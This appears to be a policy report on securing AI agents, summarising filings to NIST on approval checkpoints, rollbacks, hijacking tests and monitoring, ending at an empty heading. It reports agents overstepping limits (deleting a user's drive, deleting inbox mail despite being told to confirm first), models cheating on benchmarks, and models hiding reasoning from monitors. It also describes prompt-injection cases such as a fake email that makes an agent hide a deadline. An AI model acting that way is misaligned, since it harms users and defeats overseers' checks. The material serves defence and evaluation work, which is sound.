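An airline that doesn't trust its agent to apply the refund policy can have an employee approve each refund before it is paid. NIST asked about this kind of control and gave "approvals for consequential actions" as an example of human oversight. Several commenters recommended requiring such approvals, but others doubted that they give much protection.

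A common proposal, often called *risk-tiered approval*, is that oversight should increase with the agent's autonomy and the stakes. Wallsten and Oh Lam found versions of it in the filings of ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta. Under such a scheme, an agent might look up a supplier's contract without asking, need an employee's click to renew a $500 subscription, and need the finance director's agreement for anything above $100,000.

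Docusign, which sells electronic signature software, gave the example of a $1 million renewal made without a checkpoint. Wallsten and Oh Lam give only that outline, but an agent that manages contracts might, for example, notice that a software licence expires on Friday, find the terms unchanged, and sign for another year. It would have permission to sign, and nobody would have attacked it, but a finance director would have known that the company was planning to switch suppliers.

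TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, likewise asked for "meaningful human oversight", with limits on an agent's authority that match the organisation's tolerance for risk. However, the person approving an agent's requests may not notice a bad one.

### Agents with and without a human check

Princeton University's filing distinguishes two ways of using an agent. In *augmentation*, a person reviews and approves the agent's output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with suggested code. In *automation*, the agent's output is the final action, as when a customer service agent issues a refund with nobody watching.

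An agent that acts alone needs different controls from an assistant whose work a person reviews. The agent has to be proven reliable before deployment, and the filing says that ways to undo its actions are especially important because nobody will catch an error beforehand. The assistant can be less reliable, but it has to show its work in a form the reviewer can check.

An approval button doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work carefully. If an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, a reviewer who catches nine in ten errors cuts the failure rate to 1%. A reviewer who catches only one in ten cuts it to 9%, which is little better than no review. Princeton credits human review with making coding assistants widely usable, but says researchers have done far too little to measure how people and agents work together on longer tasks.

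The reviewer may also see few of an agent's actions. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a filing from the Center for a New American Security, describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval. They call this an illusion of oversight. An agent that decides when to ask for approval may misjudge when it is needed. They cite one that misunderstood an instruction and deleted everything on a user's hard drive.

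A checkpoint is much safer if ordinary code holds the action until the person answers than if the agent is only told to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

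### Why people approve bad requests

In Perplexity's filing, Li and colleagues warned that frequent approval requests tire people, who then approve them without careful review. The filing includes no data on this, but several sources from 2026 do.

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of approval fatigue because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

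Testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software blog. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so there must have been other reasons too.

One reason is that many approval requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

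Some programmers admit that they approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

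In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at riskier requests, namely those to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' professional contacts and social media, so people may be less careful in practice.

Yan tested three permission designs on 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were *overreach*, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

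| Design | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

In the second design, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the person. People who faced ten requests could therefore have blocked all seven, but they did no better than people who faced 18, so asking less often did not by itself make people more careful.

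The experiment is not a good test of fatigue, because it took about 11 minutes and a working programmer may face hundreds of requests. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake. Some may have approved the extra actions because they liked them. When the agent asked to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of participants in the first design agreed.

### Asking less often

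Perplexity proposed three ways to reduce the number of requests, all as directions for research.

With a risk threshold, the user sets a tolerance for risk, and the agent asks for approval only when an action's estimated risk exceeds it. This is straightforward for payments, because code can compare the amount with a limit. The risk of an email depends on what it says and who receives it, so a model would probably have to estimate it, and that estimate would have the same weaknesses as other model-based defences.

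Users may not set useful limits either. Yan's third group had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Hayum and colleagues expect that most people would never configure such rules. They want developers to build in safe default checkpoints that companies could adjust. Relying on defaults seems more realistic, although developers have a commercial reason to keep interruptions rare.

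An agent can use a user's past decisions to learn when it needs to ask for approval. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes research on this method, in which participants imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and decide what data it may use. Approval fatigue is a problem for this method. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 97% of the time but will never block anything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They add that a refusal is also ambiguous, because the user may object to one command or to the whole approach.

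Perplexity suggests complementing live approval with periodic summaries. The agent keeps working and regularly reports what it did, the risks involved and the decisions it made about permissions. Summaries interrupt people less, but people learn of a mistake only after it has happened.

Another option is to ask users to approve a whole plan rather than each action. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may have read the plans more carefully, or they may have had stronger opinions about how to do the work than about each command.

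Companies are also replacing much of the human review with a model. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment that Hyrax describes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says only about 7% of chats with its automated review are interrupted. Both companies benefit when customers can leave agents running, and Anthropic says business users of the feature ship about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss as marketing. Anthropic's reviewer failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to keep hard limits as well.

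### One agent under three designs

Suppose a company's agent renews 500 contracts a month. Of these, 480 cost $2,000 each, and 20 cost more than $10,000, including one for $1 million. The agent wrongly renews ten of the small contracts and the $1 million one. With no controls, the company loses the full price of each, $1,020,000 in total.

In this example, a person who faces 500 requests catches 10% of the mistakes, and a person with a shorter list catches 60%. These assumed rates are loosely based on the Anthropic and Yan experiments. The losses below are averages over many such months, since in any one month the company either catches the $1 million mistake or doesn't.

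1. **Approve everything.** The person makes 500 decisions and misses 90% of the mistakes. The expected loss is 0.9 × $1,020,000 = $918,000.
2. **Approve above $10,000.** The person makes 20 decisions. All ten small mistakes get through, and the large one has a 40% chance of doing so. The expected loss is $20,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $420,000.
3. **Act and allow reversal.** The person makes no decisions in advance but reads four weekly summaries, and spots 60% of the mistakes in time to cancel. The expected loss is 0.4 × $1,020,000 = $408,000. If the suppliers refuse to cancel, it is the full $1,020,000.

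The threshold looks much better than requiring approval for everything, but this depends on people being more careful when they have fewer requests. If they still catch only 10%, as Yan's results suggest is possible, the expected loss under the threshold is $20,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $920,000. The company would make 480 fewer decisions but be no better protected. The estimate for the third design may also be too optimistic, because each summary would list about 125 renewals and the reader might skim it.

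A company could combine the last two designs by requiring approval for large contracts and allowing a cancellation period for small ones. The expected loss would then be 0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $20,000 = $408,000, whether or not the supplier of the $1 million contract accepts cancellations.

A threshold for each action also misses harm that builds up in small amounts. An agent could wrongly renew 100 contracts at $9,900 each and spend $990,000 without asking anyone. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that CAISI explore *risk budgets*, which limit an agent's total exposure over a long task. With a monthly budget of $50,000 for unapproved renewals, the agent would have to ask for approval after the fifth renewal.

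All of these results depend heavily on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. A company could measure this by, for instance, slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewer blocks. Greenstadt and colleagues asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices for coding agents, with named roles, approval points and criteria for when oversight is adequate.

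### What people can and cannot undo

NIST also asked how much progress developers had made on "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of agents' unwanted actions. A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. In the simplest case, software saves a copy of the files before the agent starts and records each change. If something goes wrong, a person stops the agent, finds the last good copy and restores it.

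Undoing an agent's changes works best when the company controls everything the agent changed. Even then, restoring a 9 a.m. copy at noon may also erase three hours of other people's work. Perplexity warns that recovery mechanisms may also repeat actions or apply old results to a system that has since changed. For example, an agent might pay an invoice and crash before recording the payment. If the software restarts the task from its last saved point, it may pay the invoice again.

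Once an action has affected someone outside the company, there may be no earlier state to restore:

| Action | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Drafting an email or proposing a code change | Yes, by discarding it |
| Editing a file | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions |
| Deleting a file or database | Only if there is a backup that the agent did not also delete |
| Completing a payment | Not by itself. It can ask for a refund, which the recipient may refuse |
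| Sending an email | No. It can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted |
| Leaking data | No. It can replace a leaked password but not a leaked medical history |

An agent with read access can leak data, and a rollback cannot undo the leak. In Perplexity's example, the leak of calendar appointments to an attacker began with read access. Such access may look harmless because it changes no data, and 98% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.

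In the Future of Life Institute's filing, Mallah calls rollback "frankly underdeveloped relative to deployment pace" but gives no figures for how many products offer it. Mallah says better software would only partly help because agents act on outside systems such as email and banking, where actions are easier to take than to reverse, and the effects may spread before anyone starts a rollback. Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback among the most repeated requests in the filings, which suggests that many commenters also found current practice inadequate.

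Mallah therefore puts more weight on reducing the number of irreversible actions, and proposes three measures:

- Developers should design agents to prefer reversible actions. An agent could archive a message instead of deleting it.
- Software should *stage* actions that affect outsiders, meaning that it prepares them but waits before carrying them out. An email that sits in the outbox for an hour is reversible for that hour.
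- A person should authorise any action that is definitely irreversible.

Staging helps only if someone reviews the action before it takes effect. A weekly summary comes too late to stop an email that is sent after an hour, so the delay has to be longer than the time between reviews. For urgent work, a delay that long may do more harm than the occasional mistake.

Hayum and colleagues also treat reversible actions as lower risk and want people to approve irreversible ones explicitly. Reversibility is a better basis for risk-tiered approval than price alone. A $5,000 order that the company can cancel may need less attention than an email that costs nothing to send but contains customer records. Basing approval on reversibility would also leave people fewer requests to read. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request make clear whether the user can reverse the action.

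Sorting actions this way is difficult because reversibility depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, and turning off backups is easy to reverse. But if an agent turns off the backups and then deletes the file, the two steps together are irreversible. A system that judges each step separately could allow both. Mallah asks for research into formal methods that track reversibility across a whole sequence of actions, and ranks standards for undoing actions second, after reliable shutdown, among the work NIST should prioritise.

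The Competitive Enterprise Institute suggested testing rollbacks in *regulatory sandboxes*, programmes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. In *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information*, Reinauer says these sandboxes could provide the modified environments that NIST asked about. The sandboxes might show which rollbacks work in practice, but NIST is not a regulator, so another agency would probably have to run the programmes.

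## How an agent's security should be tested and documented

Approval rules, spending caps and rollbacks help only if they work, and a company needs some way to find out. NIST asked how developers can find an agent's weaknesses during development and how anyone could assess the security of one particular agent. The commenters proposed four main approaches, which testers can combine:

| Approach | What testers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
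|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Run the same tasks and attacks on every agent | Which agent best resists known attacks, and whether an update helped | How an agent handles an attack that someone writes later |
| Adaptive test | Revise the attack in response to the agent and its defences | That a weakness exists, and roughly how hard it is to find | That no weakness exists |
| Realistic environment | Attack a close copy of the agent as its users run it | Whether the safeguards work together | How another company's agent would do |
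| Deployment assessment | Examine what one agent reads, what it may do and who checks it | What a successful attack could cost | How often attacks succeed, unless testers also attack the agent |

### The case against fixed tests

AgentDojo is a typical fixed, or static, test. Each scenario pairs a job the user wants done with a malicious job hidden in material the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious job. Because the scenarios stay the same, a developer can compare two models fairly or check whether an update made the results worse.

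Google asked NIST for benchmarks specifically for agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, who give no details of the request. A chatbot test can examine the model's answer, but an agent test also has to check the agent's actions, such as whether it sent an email or deleted a file.

Perplexity wants better benchmarks too, both for models and for the protections around them, such as filters and system-wide limits. But Li and colleagues argue in the company's filing that static benchmarks make systems look safer than they are, because a defence that blocks known attack patterns often fails when an attacker can improvise over several steps. They want tests in which the agent works in a realistic environment and the attacker changes strategy in response to the defence. The filing has no experiment of its own on this point, but the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and CAISI's research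 support the argument.

Models can also cheat on fixed tests. CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations and found that models had looked up walkthroughs and answers for hacking challenges online. Mallah told NIST that benchmark results are not valid unless testers control for cheating. Cheating is a bigger problem for tests of skill than for hijacking tests, which have no answer to look up. But a developer could still train a model on the attacks in a public hijacking test, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it resists new attacks.

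### CAISI's hijacking study

In January 2025, staff at CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, measured how far a fixed test could understate the danger of agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how they used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then one of the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

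The main experiment had three steps:

1. The staff randomly chose some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace for practice and set others aside.
2. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks for this particular model and tried them out on the practice tasks.
3. They ran the attacks on the tasks they had set aside.

The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81% of the time. The staff had not used these tasks to write the attacks, so the increase can't come from tailoring the attacks to them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's setup.

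This is good evidence that a low score on a static test can be badly misleading. The 81% figure is a weak guide to agents in late 2026, because it comes from a single two-year-old model. CAISI also left the testing of defences against new attacks to later work.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort the attackers needed. In a test cited by Hayum and colleagues, people trying to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter dangerous content from chatbots, found four universal attacks, which took an average of 27 hours each. Against a later version, testers found none in 1,700 hours. A company could compare hours like these with the value of what its agent protects.

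An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing large amounts of data rarely succeeded but would do great damage when it did. Downloading and running a malicious script often succeeded and could enable many further attacks. A company whose agent cannot run programs could ignore the script result, but not if it had only the average.

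### A competition to hijack 13 models

CAISI's later evidence comes from a much larger exercise. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* CAISI contributed to the analysis methods and received the data.

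The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several whose weights anyone can download. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment.

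An attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it.

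Participants hijacked every model, succeeding in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so participants had not run out of working attacks by the end.

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The lower rate, which includes unsubmitted attacks, is the better measure of success per attempt, since most of those attacks had presumably failed. Counting only submissions would make the same models look four times as vulnerable.

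CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises the sharp differences in security between models. These did not consistently follow the models' general ability, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer. The results also suggest that testers learn more by attacking strong models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

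The competition made hijacking easier than usual in some ways, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. But it also made hijacking harder, because they could not follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although more skilled or better-funded attackers could presumably achieve higher rates. Neither the competition nor CAISI's earlier study tested attackers who adapt over several turns with the same agent, a threat close to Perplexity's main concern.

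Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them more vulnerable. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, helped write the paper.

### One attempt and a thousand attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds negligible, but repeated attempts add up, as they did for the customer who kept asking for a refund. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

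1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 100 attempts at 0.5%, this gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. Here are the results for three of the rates from the competition:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

On a single attempt, the most vulnerable of these models is 17 times as likely to be hijacked as the least vulnerable, but the difference almost disappears after 1,000 attempts.

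Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 but broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. An attacker who faced one of the other 24 might have kept failing for a long time.

When CAISI tried each of its five malicious jobs 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every job had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, the formula would give almost exactly 100%. Some jobs probably nearly always work eventually, while others almost never do. For example, four jobs that always succeed eventually and one that never does would average 80%. Testers should therefore repeat their attacks and report the measured success rate, rather than calculate it from a single attempt.

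### Repeatable tests in realistic conditions

The Frontier Model Forum asked CAISI to develop repeatable ways of measuring both reliability and resistance to prompt injection. It also asked NIST to consider enabling adversarial testing in "highly realistic production environments". Both requests are sensible, but they are hard to meet with one test, because a repeatable test has to stay the same while real attackers change tactics and companies keep changing their agents.

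One compromise is to collect successful attacks from an adaptive test and turn them into a fixed test. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks from the competition, and the new test ranked the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but only 45% of the fixed set's attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The choice of attacks probably explains part of this difference, because most of them had originally broken weaker models. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally broken, so even a fixed test needs several runs.

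Another option is to keep holding competitions with new scenarios and new models. Gray Swan has done so, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI developer Reflection. Results within one round are reasonably comparable, but a lower attack success rate in the next round could mean either that models have improved or that the new scenarios are harder for attackers.

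Mallah wants developers to test a copy of the full production system, including every tool and outside connection, so that the tests are realistic. Testers would plant instructions in each source the agent reads, give it conflicting orders from different people, and see how it responds to unauthorised requests for more access. They would also test it while parts of the system are failing or time is short. To test an airline's refund agent, for example, they might hide an instruction in a customer's receipt while making the payment server time out.

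The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty that pays people to find prompt injections against the agent software that companies use in their products. The bounty is close to what the Forum requested, and several developers are sponsoring it.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a test system needs strong isolation and should not contain real customers' data. Mallah also warns that results for the most advanced systems are invalid unless testers check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

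Mallah adds that people with no commercial interest in an agent should identify its risks, and that developers should not be the only judges of their own products. Outside review would make the results more credible. But outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to test a copy of the production system, and a developer could refuse or limit what they see.

### Assessing one particular agent

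A good test result for a model does not mean that every agent built on it is safe. Hayum and colleagues point out that two agents with the same model can carry very different risks. An attacker has few routes into a coding agent that runs on trusted internal systems and takes instructions only from trusted employees, but many into a customer service agent that reads email, documents and the open web.

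They propose ten factors for assessing a deployment. For an airline's refund agent, an assessor might ask these questions:

| Factor | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Input channels | Does it open customers' attachments or read only a form? |
| Memory | Can one customer's message affect later cases? |
| Permitted actions | Can it pay refunds or only recommend them? |
| Isolation | Could a hijacked agent reach the booking system? |
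| Monitoring | Does anyone check its reasoning for signs of trouble? |
| Control flow | Can a customer's text change the steps it takes? |
| Data flow | Can a customer's text change which account gets the money? |
| Reversibility | Can the airline cancel a refund after approval? |
| Logging | Could investigators reconstruct each step afterwards? |
| Human checkpoints | Which refunds need an employee's approval? |

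The assessor has to consider the answers together, because one weakness can undo a strength elsewhere. For example, if the refund agent always follows the same steps, a hidden instruction cannot add a new one. But if the agent takes the bank account number from the customer's email, an attacker can still redirect the payment.

The list helps people notice such problems, but it has no scores or weights, so two assessors could agree on all ten answers and still disagree about whether the airline should use the agent.

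Mallah would use a shorter profile to decide how much testing an agent needs. It covers how independently the agent acts, how much authority it has, how much harm it could cause and where it operates. An internal research assistant that can only read files would get a lighter assessment than a group of agents that can make payments. This would focus testing where a failure would do the most harm, although someone still has to set the boundaries between levels.

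Any such assessment covers only one configuration of the agent. If the airline lets the refund agent read email or switches it to a newer model, the old assessment may no longer apply. The airline knows when it adds a tool, but it may have to rely on the model's developer to disclose changes to the model.

### What model developers should pass on

NIST asked what information model developers could give the companies that build on their models. This was not a priority question, and Wallsten and Oh Lam list only ten filers that named it among the questions they answered. Six named the question about documentation for users. Others answered the whole group of questions on assessment and may have covered both subjects.

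Hayum and colleagues, whose filing is not in the roundup, suggested cryptographic proof of which developer, model and scaffolding lie behind an agent. How much anyone could prove depends on who runs what:

- **Closed models.** A developer that runs its own model can sign each response to show which version produced it. It cannot vouch for scaffolding that a customer wrote.
- **Open-weight models in the cloud.** The cloud provider can confirm that a particular model ran on its machines.
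- **Open-weight models on the operator's own computers.** The operator can alter the model and misreport what it is, so this kind of proof may not be feasible.

A signed version number would confirm to the airline that its agent still runs on the model it tested. However, a signature shows only who made a claim, so the airline still has to trust the signer. The signature also does not show how well the model resists attacks.

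Mallah proposed a mandatory *AI bill of materials* that would list an agent's models, scaffolding, tools and outside services, with their origins, versions and known vulnerabilities. It is modelled on the lists of software components that some federal buyers already require. The airline could then quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw in a tool affected its agent.

A list of known vulnerabilities works less well for the model itself than for ordinary software. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and a programmer can fix it and confirm the fix. Hayum and colleagues note that a model's weaknesses are harder to reproduce and that developers cannot remove them as precisely. It is also difficult to confirm that retraining has removed a weakness.

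Test results would therefore be more useful to the airline than a list of flaws. CAISI's findings suggest that the results should include the success rate for each kind of harmful action, the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt, and which version of the agent and which safeguards they faced. Without these details, the airline could not tell whether a reported success rate of 2% came from old attacks that developers already know or from skilled attackers working for weeks.

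### What disclosure could give attackers

NIST also asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. Publishing a working attack is the clearest case, because attacks that break strong models often work on others and could endanger the users of many products. Details of a defence can help attackers too, as they did against one of the 12 published defences.

The competition shows how researchers can share such material selectively. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, along with the software for running the tests. They described the most widely effective attacks only in general terms.

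This arrangement protects users while developers work on fixes. But an airline choosing a model would not receive the attacks, so it could not rerun them on its own agent. The researchers partly solve this by offering to run the full test on request.

Publishing attack success rates is much safer than publishing the attacks themselves. An attacker might use the rates to choose which model to target first, but wouldn't learn from them how to break it. Protecting users is therefore a weak reason for a developer to keep its overall results secret.

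### What developers had published

Public information about agents' safety was scarce at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by December 31. A commenter attached the paper to a submission to NIST.

The researchers chose widely used, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They searched public documents and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each product, including eight on safety, but did not test the agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

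Other findings bear directly on what a buyer could learn:

- The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents.
- They found no information about testing by outsiders for 23.
- Only four had a *system card* for the agent itself, meaning a document that sets out its abilities, tests and safeguards. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
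- Nine had published scores for capability, and many of the same agents lacked published safety evaluations.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty.

Most of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often read a safety report on the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that this can give false assurance, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. HubSpot, for instance, cannot foresee every use customers will make of the agents they build with its software, and those customers cannot inspect the model. HubSpot said an outside firm had tested its system for security flaws, but it published neither the methods nor the results.

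A company with an empty entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. The Index is also a year old, and some companies may have published more since.

The researchers found no safety evaluations or outside testing for some agents, including Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. A few months later, the company told NIST that agents need rigorous, adaptive security tests.

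## Monitoring agents and reporting incidents

Companies need records to find out what their agents are doing once they are in use. TechNet told NIST that developers and deployers should build in robust logging and monitoring so they can see how an agent uses its tools and whether its security controls work. Hayum and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security, asked for comprehensive records that nobody can alter. Other respondents wanted NIST to decide which failures count as incidents, or to help companies share lessons from them.

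### When every log entry is authorised

Hayum and colleagues warn that an attacker could direct a hospital's database agent to extract patients' data. To add invented details, suppose the agent looks up records for staff and sends referral files to outside clinics. A doctor asks it to refer one patient to a heart specialist, but it opens the records of 3,000 patients and sends them all to the specialist's clinic.

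A main theme of the Foundation for American Innovation's filing was that someone has to detect when an AI agent with valid credentials and legitimate permissions departs from its authorised purpose. An ordinary security log would show nothing that looks like a break-in, because the agent was allowed to take each recorded action, such as opening a record or sending a file to an approved address.

The hospital also can't tell from the log what went wrong. A letter from the clinic might have contained a hidden instruction, or the agent might have acted on a false note in its memory. A scheduling agent might have passed on a garbled request, or the model might have misread the doctor's request. Each cause would need a different fix. The hospital can't reliably find the cause by rerunning the task, because the agent may act differently the second time.

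The fullest list of what to record comes from outside the docket. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper from September, drew on 23 experts from universities and from companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Applied to the hospital, their main items would answer these questions:

| What to record | What it could tell the hospital |
|---|---|
| Messages between the user and the agent | Did anyone ask for 3,000 records? |
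| Outside material the agent read, and its source | Did a letter contain a hidden instruction? |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and results | Which records did the agent open, and where did it send them? |
| The identity and permissions behind each call | Was it using the doctor's access or its own? |
| Everything read from or written to memory | Did an old note tell it to include other patients? |
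| Messages between agents, and the chain of delegation | Did another agent change the request? |
| The freedom the agent had by design, and the freedom it used | Should a person have approved the transfer, and did anyone? |
| The model's written reasoning | What did it output before it acted? |

Pustozerova and colleagues say that companies should save the model's full input as the agent works, because manipulated text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The records also have to make sense to a reader. If an agent operates a computer through its screen, a log might record that it clicked on a certain part of a page, but the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

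The list is based on expert judgement. The paper does not test whether investigators with all these records solve more cases, and it leaves open which items should be mandatory. The model's reasoning is probably the least reliable item. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for "bad thoughts" taught it to hide them while it kept misbehaving.

### Learning what is normal

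Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise the commenters' view of continuous monitoring as "essential but immature". They report that the Partnership on AI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Splunk all said that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Splunk sells monitoring software and would gain from more demand for it, but the other two have no such product. On its website, the Partnership on AI argues for automated, real-time detection of failures because an agent's mistakes can directly cause financial loss or disrupt critical processes.

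Hayum and colleagues mention some existing monitoring products, including a Google Cloud service that watches the environments where agents run for threats such as malicious code, and a Microsoft one that looks for prompt injections and data leaks. They say the field lacks common definitions, and they want CAISI to help develop a shared taxonomy of abnormal agent behaviour so that companies agree on which signs to watch for and when to raise an alarm. They would model it on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams already use.

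Elastic, which sells search and security software, proposed an "Agentic SOC". A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the proposed system would learn how agents normally behave, isolate suspicious ones, and roll back their actions before the damage spreads.

At the hospital, software might learn that the agent usually opens 30 to 60 records a day, raise an alarm at 100, and cut the agent off long before it opened 3,000. But if the file had already left the hospital, a rollback could not bring it back.

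A baseline like this can flag legitimate work and miss real exposures. A legitimate annual audit of 2,000 records would set off the alarm. An agent that wrongly attached five extra patients' records every day would stay far below the limit, yet it would expose 1,825 records in a year. A new agent has no history from which to set a baseline, and a model update can change what is normal.

The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that CAISI explore ways to measure how far an agent has drifted from its stated intent. The doctor asked for one patient's referral, so this measure would flag the agent for opening even five other records, while the audit would not. However, software would have to work out what a request in ordinary language implies, which will often require another model with the same weaknesses as other model-based defences.

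Hayum and colleagues think operators can probably detect a known agent that has been hijacked or become misaligned, because it may suddenly request more resources or open data that doesn't fit its stated purpose. They expect less success with strangers' agents, which may be built to avoid detection. The filing gives no detection rates for either kind of agent.

### Private data in the logs

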